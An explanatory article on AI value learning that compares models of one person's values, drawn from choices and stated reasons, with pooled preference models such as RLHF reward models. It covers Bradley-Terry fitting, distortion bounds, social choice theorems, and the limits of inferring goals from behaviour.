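# Learning one person's values from their choices and stated reasons, compared with learning the preferences of a population

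## Values, choices, reasons, and the two kinds of model

Value learning is the attempt to build a computer model of what people care about from their choices and what they say about those choices. Most of this work in artificial intelligence combines many people's comparisons into one model, which developers use to shape how a system answers everyone. A smaller line of research fits a model to one person, either to predict that person's judgments or to describe what matters to them. The two kinds of model share much of their mathematics, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

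Suppose a town asks its residents about subsidies for solar panels, and one resident backs them. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses solar panels to show why such a choice is hard to interpret. She may care about sustainability, about saving money, about both, or about neither, perhaps because her brother installs panels. Her choice is the same in all four cases, but her reasons would matter if the council later proposed a scheme that cuts emissions and raises bills. Asking her why may help, but her answer can conflict with the council's own reading of the subsidy. The council may have linked it to sustainability because of what other residents wrote, while she writes only about her electricity bill.

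### Value, preference, choice, rationale

A *value* is something a person treats as a reason for acting across many situations, such as honesty or self-determination. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Schwartz (2023) uses this breadth to distinguish values from attitudes and norms, which usually attach to particular actions or objects. Obedience, for example, can bear on work, school, sport and family. Values are also ordered by importance, and on Schwartz's account that order guides action, because almost any act serves some values at the expense of others. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but mean giving up some pleasure, stimulation and self-direction. We therefore learn little from the fact that someone values tradition unless we also know what they would give up for it.

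A *preference* is a comparison in which a person holds X to be better than Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences in one respect from preferences all things considered. Someone comparing two building designs may prefer one for its looks and the other for its sustainability, and still has to form an overall view. A *choice* is an act that leaves a record, such as a vote, a rating, or a division of 100 points among six policies. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him. One argument against the idea is that choices also depend on beliefs. For example, a resident who wrongly thinks that panels never pay for themselves may turn down a subsidy that fits her own priorities.

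A *rationale* is a person's spoken or written report of their motivating reason for a choice, meaning the reason they acted on. The report can be complete, partial or wrong. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons from normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whatever the agent has in mind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, but the ministers may be acting because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, which would be a motivating reason. A third kind, explanatory reasons, are facts that account for an act without being what the agent acted on. Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened, and the fact that he believed in it explains the killing.

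Liscio and colleagues justify relying on a person's rationale with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing is "deliberatively consequential". Someone who values privacy, for example, will consider effects on privacy when she decides what to do. If she made her choice this way, the values she weighed should appear in her rationale. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only to the extent that she actually weighed her values and can report how she did so.

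Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer values from single opinions without any rationale. A survey respondent who picks protecting freedom of speech as the country's most important goal probably cares about openness and tolerance, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Pooled preference models usually start from pairwise comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. To turn a pile of such marks into scores, developers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

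P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and P is the probability that a judge picks A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or 73 percent. With no gap P is 50 percent, and with a gap of 3 it is 95 percent. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change P, because the formula uses only the difference between them, so a single score has no meaning on its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, points out that only differences can be recovered from pairwise data.

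The scores come from a *reward model*, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes how this model is fitted. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, which raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. If 60 people in 100 pick A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 0.41. The gap is the same for a single person who picks A six times in ten, so one can't tell from the scores which of these happened.

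Once fitted, the reward model scores the AI system's answers in place of the human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an algorithm then changes the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A simpler method leaves the system unchanged. The system writes several answers to each question, and the user sees the one with the highest score. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert now counts preference training as one of three methods that developers apply after a model's initial training, along with imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

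One can use the Bradley-Terry model without believing that human values are numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, treats it as a local approximation that is popular because it gives a simple loss function. The formula can also be fitted to one resident's comparisons alone. The result is a personal model, but it contains no more information about her reasons than the comparisons did.

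### What a personal value model can look like

The simplest form is a *value ranking*, which orders a fixed list of values by their importance to one person. Liscio and colleagues use five values from a Dutch survey on energy policy: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. Each participant gets their own ranking, with ties allowed. A ranking can show that a resident puts self-determination above cost-effectiveness, but not by how much. It also requires that she can compare every pair of values. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that some people may find two values incomparable, and treat the complete ordering as a first step.

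Numerical weights can show how much each value matters to a person. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) starts from a questionnaire in which people rate, from 1 to 6, how similar they are to the person in each of 57 short descriptions. The answers give a score on each of 19 values from Schwartz's theory. Subtracting the person's average score from each of these gives the weights, which are positive for values that matter more to them than average and negative for those that matter less. For each question the person asks, a language model marks every value as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1), and the program multiplies this mark by the person's weight. For example, suppose someone with invented weights of 1.2 on self-direction, 0.3 on achievement and −0.4 on security asks whether to leave a steady job. If the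 marks are 1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 1.2, 0.15 and −0.4. The system then has instructions to answer in light of self-direction and achievement, and to play down security.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to learn the weights one person gives to different values without a questionnaire. A program first learns how well each option serves each value, then uses the person's observed choices to work out how they combine the values.

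Some philosophers doubt that there are such weights to find. Robert Nozick held that reasons do not have weights in advance, and that deciding partly involves assigning them. If Nozick is right, a fitted weight summarises how a person has decided so far, but may not have guided those decisions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes the related objection that adding up weighted values settles every trade-off automatically, so a person who is torn looks the same as a person who is mildly in favour.

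A *value profile* is a short text about what a person cares about. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one language model reads a person's ratings (of whether comments are toxic, for example) and writes down the values that would account for them. Another model reads only the profile and predicts how the same person rated other items. A major advantage is that the person can also read the profile and object to it. However, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that free text has no built-in account of what a value is, so it can carry other signals along with values and gives a system little structure to reason with.

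More text is not always better, either. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also wrote out all 19 weights in words and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Its answers matched the person's order of values with a rank correlation of 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation rose to 0.37 when they named only the values that mattered for the question, as in the job example, and was 0.13 when they gave no personal information. A language model rated the answers, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of human readers.

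In the last form, researchers give a language model the person's record without summarizing it and ask the model to work out the rest. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, turned answers to the World Values Survey, a large international study, into plain statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". The model reads 50 to 200 statements from one respondent, then tries to pick that respondent's answers to 39 other questions. A *digital twin* takes this further. It is a language model given a large record of one real person's answers and instructed to answer as that person. Such a record may contain a great deal of information, but it doesn't include a list of values that the person could check.

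### Where personal and pooled models part ways

The most obvious difference is that a standard reward model keeps one score for each answer and drops the identity of whoever compared the answers, while a personal model keeps the link between each judgment and the person who made it. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes the standard model as fitted to an "average user" who may not exist. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the pooled score depends on how developers sampled and combined the comparisons, so it is not a neutral human preference.

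That link alone does not supply reasons. Edelman and colleagues criticize preference models for capturing "the what of a choice, not the why". Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in such a model whether the motive is ambition or social pressure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that preferences miss the "thick semantic content" of values. Both criticisms apply equally to models of one person's choices and models of a population's. Whether a model is personal is separate from whether it contains reasons, so if an experiment changes both at once, we cannot tell which made the difference.

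The models also differ in whose judgments they predict. A pooled model that gives answer A a 60 percent chance may be exactly right about the population but of little use for predicting the solar-panel resident's answer. Sorensen and colleagues note that combining models of individuals can give the spread of opinion in a group, but the spread alone does not show which people disagree. Researchers usually test a personal model on *held-out judgments*, which are answers the person gave that were kept from the model. Even a very good model will fall short of a perfect score, because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice.

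A personal model makes a claim about a particular person, who can say that it is wrong. It is harder for one person to dispute a pooled model, since an annotator's preference for B is consistent with a prediction that put A at 60 percent. Liscio and colleagues propose software that would ask participants whether it has interpreted their written reasons correctly, starting with those whose choices and reasons disagree most. Their own trial used existing annotations in place of participants' replies. Poole and Jahanbakhsh are more wary of relying on users' judgments, because someone asked whether an answer reflects their values may be reacting to other qualities of the answer that changed at the same time. They instead compare answers with the questionnaire, so they use the person's own account only once, at the start.

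### Predicting answers and describing reasons

Researchers can design a model to predict a person's answers or to capture their reasons. Jiang and colleagues test prediction by counting how many answers the model gets right. Liscio and colleagues want a ranking that reflects why a participant chose as they did. Poole and Jahanbakhsh want the priorities in a system's advice to match those in the user's profile, and they say outright that they are not trying to predict choices.

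A model can succeed at predicting a person's choices but fail at describing her values, or the reverse. A model of the solar-panel resident that puts sustainability first and one that puts saving money first will agree about every subsidy that is both green and cheap, so a perfect score on such questions would not favour either description. A correct account of her values can still predict her choices badly, because they also depend on habit, pressure from other people, and what she thinks panels cost. Held-out judgments can be evidence about her reasons only if the candidate reasons predict different answers to some of the questions, such as one about a green scheme that raises bills.

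## Theory: what one model of many people's preferences loses

Suppose two towns of 100 residents each compare two energy plans, A and B. In the divided town, 60 people always choose A and 40 always choose B. In the undecided town, every resident chooses A six times in ten. As the 60-in-100 example above showed, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit gives both towns the same score gap, ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. Both towns also have the same average penalty, 0.673.

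In the divided town, a separate model of each resident could predict every answer, while the pooled model's best guess is wrong about the same forty people every time. In the undecided town, separate models would predict no better than the pooled one. Researchers could tell the towns apart by asking everyone twice. Each resident's two answers would always agree in the divided town, but would agree only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) in the undecided one. This works only if the researchers record who gave which answer.

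### How much people care

Now suppose that some residents care more than others. On the formula's scale, sixty people gain 3 if the town picks A over B, and forty lose 10. B is therefore better by an average of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 per person. Each of the sixty chooses A with probability about 0.953, and each of the forty with probability about 0.00005. The pooled probability of choosing A is about 0.57, so A scores about 0.29 higher than B.

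The size of the forty residents' loss hardly affects their answers. Someone who prefers B by 5 already chooses it 99.3 percent of the time, and doubling the gap to 10 raises this only to 99.995 percent.

Fitting a model to each person does not solve this. Suppose a resident chooses B twenty times in a row. A gap of 5 gives that record a probability of 87 percent, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.9 percent, so the record barely favours one over the other. The best-fitting gap is infinite, so the developer has to limit it with some assumption. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that enough noisy answers from one person would eventually reveal that person's utilities (numbers for how good each option is for them), up to a constant. Compromise plans would make this more practical. Three spaced evenly between A and B would split the gap of 10 into four gaps of 2.5,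 where people do sometimes contradict themselves. The method still assumes that everyone's consistency rises with strength of preference in the same way. If it doesn't, a resident who answers carefully and rarely slips would be mistaken for one with strong preferences.

### What the pooled score measures

With more than two options, each option's pooled score depends on all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pooled fitting ranks options by their Borda count, a quantity from an old voting rule. Here, it is an option's average chance of winning a comparison with the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value.

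Adding a plan C to the divided town's options can make the pooled model rank B above A, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Suppose the sixty rank the plans A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A. Plan A beats B in 60 percent of comparisons and C in 60 percent, for an average of 60 percent. Plan B beats A in 40 percent and C in 100 percent, for an average of 70 percent, so the pooled model now puts B first.

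The forty put C between B and A, which hints that they dislike A strongly and gives some reason to welcome this result. But the hint depends on which plans are on the list. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is an average of percentiles, where each person's percentile for a plan is the share of options they like less. A plan therefore gets the lowest percentile whether the person detests it or finds it slightly worse than the rest.

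Pooled fitting orders options by average utility when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. That condition fails if people disagree much more about some options than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and mildly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The pooled model learns to leave the grant out, which greatly harms the few who need it.

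Processing the same data differently could not fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any deterministic method that works from anonymous comparisons would put the average utilities of some population in the wrong order, even with unlimited data. They caution that catering to the people with the most extreme views could also be dangerous, so they do not conclude that developers should always favour intense preferences. They also warn that the Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport. For example, the sixty could rank B below C to lower B's score.

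A pooled model can at least show disagreement if it gives each answer a spread of scores instead of one number. Developers can treat a wide spread as a warning that something is missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. In one version of the model, the text of the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores after training on only the helpfulness ratings, 77 percent after training on only the harmlessness ratings, and 53 percent after training on both.

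### How large the loss can be

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*, which is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β sets how reliably people's answers follow their utilities. The energy example fits this scale with β = 10 if the sixty value A at 0.3 and B at 0, and the forty value A at 0 and B at 1. Plan A then averages 0.18 and plan B averages 0.40, so picking A gives a ratio of 2.2.

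Some loss is unavoidable when each person answers only one comparison. With enough options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is 1.08 for β = 1, about 2.5 for β = 5 and about 5 for β = 10. The proof uses a small minority who care intensely about one option. Take β = 5, and suppose that about 9 percent of people value option X at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value X at 0 and every other option at 0.04. Every pair of options then splits the population's answers exactly evenly, so the data contain no sign that X is special. Yet its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other option.

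RLHF does worse than this minimum. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, or twice the minimum. It can grow exponentially with β when developers also require the trained system to stay close to the original model, as they usually do. Gölz and colleagues construct an example in which people compare option C far more often than A or B, so the scores of A and B mostly reflect how each does against C. A tiny minority who love B can then lift it above A, although most people would choose A over B if asked directly.

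Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum exactly. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. But it would still pick plan A in the energy example, because A wins 57 percent of the comparisons. These guarantees are for the worst possible population, and ordinary losses may be much smaller.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, ask how much a system gains by giving different groups different answers. In their simplest example, half the users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite values. Any single policy for everyone has an average utility of 1/2, while giving each group the response it prefers raises the average to 1.

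Brodkey and colleagues also tested a group-based method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The method learned from one simulated comparison per person, and they used held-out ratings to check how well it served six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Its average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning applied to everyone at once. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, so learning one policy for the whole population left the worst-served group worse off than no learning. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, which probably helped. They also prove that the worst-case bound does not improve if the group labels carry no information about what people like.

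### How far Arrow's theorem applies

Writers on pooled preferences often cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Suppose a rule handles every possible set of individual rankings, always gives a complete and consistent group ranking, and puts X above Y whenever everyone does. Suppose also that the group's order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that any such rule always copies the same person's strict preferences.

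Majority voting meets all the conditions when there are only two plans, so the theorem doesn't apply there. It does apply to pooled fitting with three or more options if people answer from fixed rankings and all pairs come up equally often. The fitted scores always give a complete and consistent order, place one option above another when everyone prefers it, and don't copy one person's ranking. Independence must therefore fail, as it did when plan C reversed the order of A and B.

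Gârbacea cites the theorem as a motivation for personal models, but acknowledges that its formal conditions "do not transfer directly" to RLHF, which fits continuous scores to probabilistic choices. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that replacing rankings with numbers does not remove the impossibility if each person's utilities have their own zero and unit. The impossibility disappears if a utility gain of 3 means the same for everyone, because adding up utilities then satisfies the corresponding conditions.

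Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, justify adding up utilities with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If a group's preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then a weighted sum of the members' utilities must represent the group's preferences. The theorem does not determine the weights. Arrow's theorem is also irrelevant where each user gets their own answer, because nobody needs a group ranking. Arrow did not prove that all ways of combining preferences are equally bad, though Gârbacea is right that choosing one is itself a value choice.

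### Three ways to reach a group decision

A developer can fit one model to everyone's pooled data, sort people into clusters and fit a model to each cluster, or fit a model to each person and combine the results. The table applies these methods to the town where sixty people gain 3 from plan A and forty lose 10.

| Method | Result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the answers, then fit | A, by 0.29 | Anonymous comparisons |
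| Sort people into clusters | A for sixty people, B for forty | Several answers per person, and a further rule if the town can have only one plan |
| Fit each person, then vote | A, by 60 votes to 40 | The direction of each person's preference |
| Fit each person, then average | B, by 2.2 | The strength of each preference, on a common scale |
| Fit each person, then let one chosen at random decide | A with a 60 percent chance, B with 40 percent | The direction of each person's preference |

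*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) describes an earlier study that pooled people's preferences, and a proposed replacement for it. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are medically incompatible with them. In the pooled study, 289 people compared eight fictional patients who differed in age, drinking and history of cancer. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to all their choices gave a weight of 1 to a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no cancer. An otherwise identical patient who drank heavily got 0.103, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer got 0.003. The exchange used these weights only to choose among matchings that produced the largest possible number of transplants. Still, the weights always favored light drinkers over otherwise identical heavy drinkers, although some participants had chosen the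 other way.

Freedman's replacement estimates how the importance of age, drinking and cancer varies across the population. The program draws new weights from that distribution for each patient-donor pair that enters the exchange. In simulations, the typical recipient ranked 3.24 out of 8 in the drawn preference order, where 1 is best, compared with 3.66 with pooled weights and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. This comparison favours the new method because it scores each match by the same drawn preferences the method used to select it. The method also makes a patient's priority depend partly on chance, which some people would find harder to accept than a fixed rule.

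*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses nine choices between train routes from each of 388 travellers in Switzerland. Its model explains each choice by three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. A single set of weights for everyone matched 80.7 percent of choices on average, and three clusters of travellers, each with its own weights, matched 84.5 percent. Some of this rise is automatic, because the program puts each traveller in the cluster that best fits their choices.

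The descriptions changed much more than the accuracy did. The single model put nearly all its weight on comfort. With three clusters, about 262 people were in a comfort cluster, 88 in one that mostly weighted time, and 38 in one that mostly weighted cost. People on business trips were more than twice as common in the time cluster as in the whole sample, although the program had no information about the purpose of a trip. This is some evidence that the clusters reflect real differences. But the researchers defined comfort as fewer changes and more frequent trains, and assumed that all travellers shared that definition. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions in simulated societies, with a separate policy for each cluster.

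*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) starts from individual value systems that other researchers had estimated for 876 participants in the Dutch energy survey, which Liscio and colleagues also used. In its method, people with similar value systems move towards a shared one, and each person has a limit on how far apart they and their partners can be. The tightest limit produced 45 groups, many with a single member, and looser limits produced 8, 3 and 1. The limits came from the distances between participants' estimated value systems, and nobody had asked the participants how much they would concede.

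When residents were clustered into eight groups, one group's favourite policy was another's least favourite, namely making the municipality a supplier of sustainable energy to the whole country. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas. That would work only if like-minded residents live near each other and the policy can vary by area. Otherwise the council still has to resolve the disagreement, even though the clusters describe it accurately.

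Some systems fit a model to each person, then combine those models into a single one that makes the decisions. The best-known example uses the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a model to each of about 1.3 million visitors, then averaged the fitted weights into one summary model so that it could make decisions fast enough.

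WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, models people separately and combines their preferences only when there is a decision to make. They built it with a nonprofit that distributes donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff each helped build a model of their own views on who should get a donation. For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The designers openly chose the Borda count as a voting rule, whereas in RLHF it is a side effect of the fitting method.

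If each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the outcome, as Wojtowicz and colleagues assume, averaging people's weights gives a model that maximizes total welfare. But averaging also lets people gain by exaggerating. In the energy example, one of the sixty residents who gain 3 could reverse the result by claiming to gain 224. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can benefit from misreporting if people vote on each question or if one person chosen at random decides. However, both methods ignore how much people care, so the forty residents who lose 10 count for no more than if they had lost 1.

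Developers can also lose this information by accident. They often rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 so that nobody dominates. With two options, rescaling turns every preference into a gap of 1, so averaging gives the same result as a vote.

### The case for personal models, and the replies

Gârbacea argues that language models should learn individual preferences wherever they can. If 60 percent of annotators like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats, a model trained on their pooled preferences learns to be direct and serves the 40 percent badly. The problem grows when people differ in several ways, since with a 60–40 split on three unrelated traits, only about 22 percent of users are in the majority on all three. Gârbacea expects personal models to help people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off, and cites improvements of 15 to 30 percent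 on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks. The argument is strongest for preferences such as tone and length, where suiting one user takes nothing away from another.

A practical objection is that separate models for billions of people would cost too much and need too much data. Gârbacea replies that developers can keep one large model and add a small set of parameters for each user. One existing system serves thousands of these additions from a single graphics processor. A few examples per user may be enough data. This is plausible for writing style, but much less so for moral priorities, where even twenty consistent choices can leave the strength of a preference almost unknown.

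Critics also worry about shared standards, because regulators will find it harder to audit a system that behaves differently for every user, and users will find it harder to compare their treatment. Gârbacea answers with "bounded personalization", in which style, tone and level of detail can vary freely, and value-laden topics can vary with safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties must stay the same for everyone. This answers the objection in the clearest cases, but many moral questions are value-laden topics, where people are likely to disagree about the safeguards themselves.

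The risk of manipulation is harder to answer. A detailed model of someone's values and weaknesses could help a company find the arguments that person is least able to resist, or gradually shift their preferences in a profitable direction. Gârbacea responds that pooled models influence people too, by making them more alike. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make a personal profile any safer. The proposed safeguards address the danger better, particularly the right to see, correct and delete what the system has inferred. These safeguards also require a profile that the person can understand, which rules out many of the most convenient ways to build one.

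Even with personal models, people need common rules when one decision binds everyone. A donated kidney goes to one patient, and a town's wind farm affects supporters and opponents alike. Gârbacea accepts that behaviour affecting other people should follow universal rules, and proposes setting them through transparent deliberation. Participants will disagree, so they will need a way to combine their views. Personal models could improve the deliberation by showing who disagrees and perhaps why, but the town would still have to decide whether to count residents' votes or weigh how much each would lose.

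## Theory: what one person's choices can and cannot show

A personal model can show a council why a resident disagrees only if the evidence about her supports a single account of her values. Her choices alone are never enough, however many researchers observe. Researchers also have to assume how her values lead to her choices, and under different assumptions they can infer opposite values from the same choices.

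### Inferring goals from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse version starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would account for it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first algorithms in 2000. The main attraction is that goals carry over to new situations better than a record of past actions does. For example, if a commuter's usual coast road closes, a program that has inferred that she likes the view can suggest another scenic route, but a program that only copies her past choices can't.

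The search needs an assumption about how goals turn into actions. Many methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they pick option c with a probability proportional to exp(β × U(c)). Here U(c) is the option's expected utility, and β sets how reliably they pick the better option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so standard reward models use the same assumption.

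Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter, since doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged. We can resolve some of it by observing more varied choices, such as how the solar-panel resident votes on a green scheme that raises bills. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a further ambiguity that can remain however many situations we observe, because we don't know how rational the person is.

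### Three people who behave alike

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner*, which turns R into actions and includes the person's biases. They ask whether an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation can work out R. In the table below, a resident makes three choices, and three different accounts of her fit all of them.

| Choice | What she does | Rational, with goal R | Perfectly anti-rational, with goal −R | No goal, fixed habits |
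|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels or no panels | Panels | 3 against 1, takes the higher | −3 against −1, takes the lower | 0 against 0, always panels |
| Bus or car | Bus | 2 against 0, takes the higher | −2 against 0, takes the lower | 0 against 0, always the bus |
| Repair or replace | Repair | 4 against 3, takes the higher | −4 against −3, takes the lower | 0 against 0, always repairs |

Any goal is consistent with any behaviour, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever its goal. The resident could love coal and still install panels if what she loves has no effect on what she does.

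Held-out judgments can't distinguish the three accounts, because all three predict every judgment correctly. The accounts differ in what they imply an assistant should do for her. An assistant working from R would help her get panels, one working from −R would try to stop her, and one working from no goal would have no reason to do either. Suppose an assistant must choose between two options for her, and under her goal the first might score 1 and the second −1, or the reverse. Whichever it picks, she may lose 2, the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which some goal consistent with the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half of the maximum, whatever the assistant does.

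### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

In any account that fits the resident, running the planner on the goal reproduces her behaviour, so no such account can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The strange accounts are barely longer than that description. A programmer who has it needs only a few more lines to add that she has no goal and acts this way anyway, or that her only goal is to act exactly this way. Putting one minus sign in front of the goal and another in front of the planner in the most reasonable account also produces an account that fits just as well and is almost as short.

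A reasonable account is probably longer than the strange ones, because it has to include her mistakes and their size. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of one person would have to specify how strongly irrelevant numbers sway her, and why they matter more for chocolate than for wine. We can't infer this from her behaviour, because calling something a mistake requires a view of what she really wanted. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person can judge differently on different occasions.

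The claim that reasonable accounts are longer is a conjecture. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right account was a single character. But R and −R have nearly the same length in any ordinary language, and that alone shows that we can't use simplicity to determine what the resident wants.

### Assumptions that would settle it

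Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody could derive from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. People evidently share some of them already, since they judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree.

Noisy rationality is one such assumption. It rules out the anti-rational resident, because a noisily rational person picks the better option more often than the worse one, and the resident with no goal, because a noisily rational person without a goal would choose at random. But it also treats a repeated mistake as a preference. Suppose an energy company writes to a resident twenty times to offer a better tariff, and she accepts once. In a noisily rational model, staying scores about 2.9 higher than switching, since ln(19) ≈ 2.9. In another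 model, switching scores 1 higher, so she accepts 73 percent of the offers she reads, but she reads only about one letter in fifteen. Both models predict that she accepts about 5 percent of offers, but only the second implies that she would be glad if someone switched her tariff. The ambiguity is therefore a practical problem even when nobody suspects her of working against her own goals.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Ignoring junk mail then counts as a reasonable habit, and choices that someone has thought about for longer count as better evidence of what they want. They suggest this may avoid the problem that simplicity leaves open. As an assumption about the planner, it is the kind of addition that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. But Armstrong and Mindermann doubted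 a related idea, that human biases were optimal in the environments where people evolved, because they thought it extremely difficult to apply and because people's goals differ from what evolution selected for.

### What a stated reason adds

The resident could settle the question of the letters by telling us that she never opened them. A stated reason can also separate two values that predict the same choice. Suppose a resident who backs a solar subsidy is equally likely to be doing so for the climate or to save money, and that 80 percent of people who back it to save money mention their electricity bills when asked why, as do 20 percent of those who back it for the climate. If she mentions her bill, there is an 80 percent chance that she backs the subsidy to save money.

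But perhaps people in her town consider saving money the sensible answer, and 60 percent of both kinds of resident give it. Then her answer leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, and a researcher who assumed the earlier figures would be confident for no good reason.

Strictly speaking, the Armstrong-Mindermann result applies to rationales too, because writing a rationale is also behaviour. Trusting a rationale is therefore another normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting people's assessments of their own rationality, since even the order of questions can change how people describe their values. Psychologists have also found cases in which people's stated reasons had little to do with their choices.

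The philosophical case for trusting reasons comes from Samuel Scheffler's essay on valuing in *Equality and Tradition*. Scheffler argues that valuing something is different from wanting it or believing that it is good. A smoker can want a cigarette without valuing smoking, and someone can think chess is worthwhile without valuing it personally. He holds that a person who values something believes it is valuable, is liable to feel certain emotions about it, regards those emotions as fitting, and tends to treat facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do. Someone who values a friendship will feel guilty about letting the friend down, think the guilt is deserved, and count the friend's need for help as a reason to cancel other plans.

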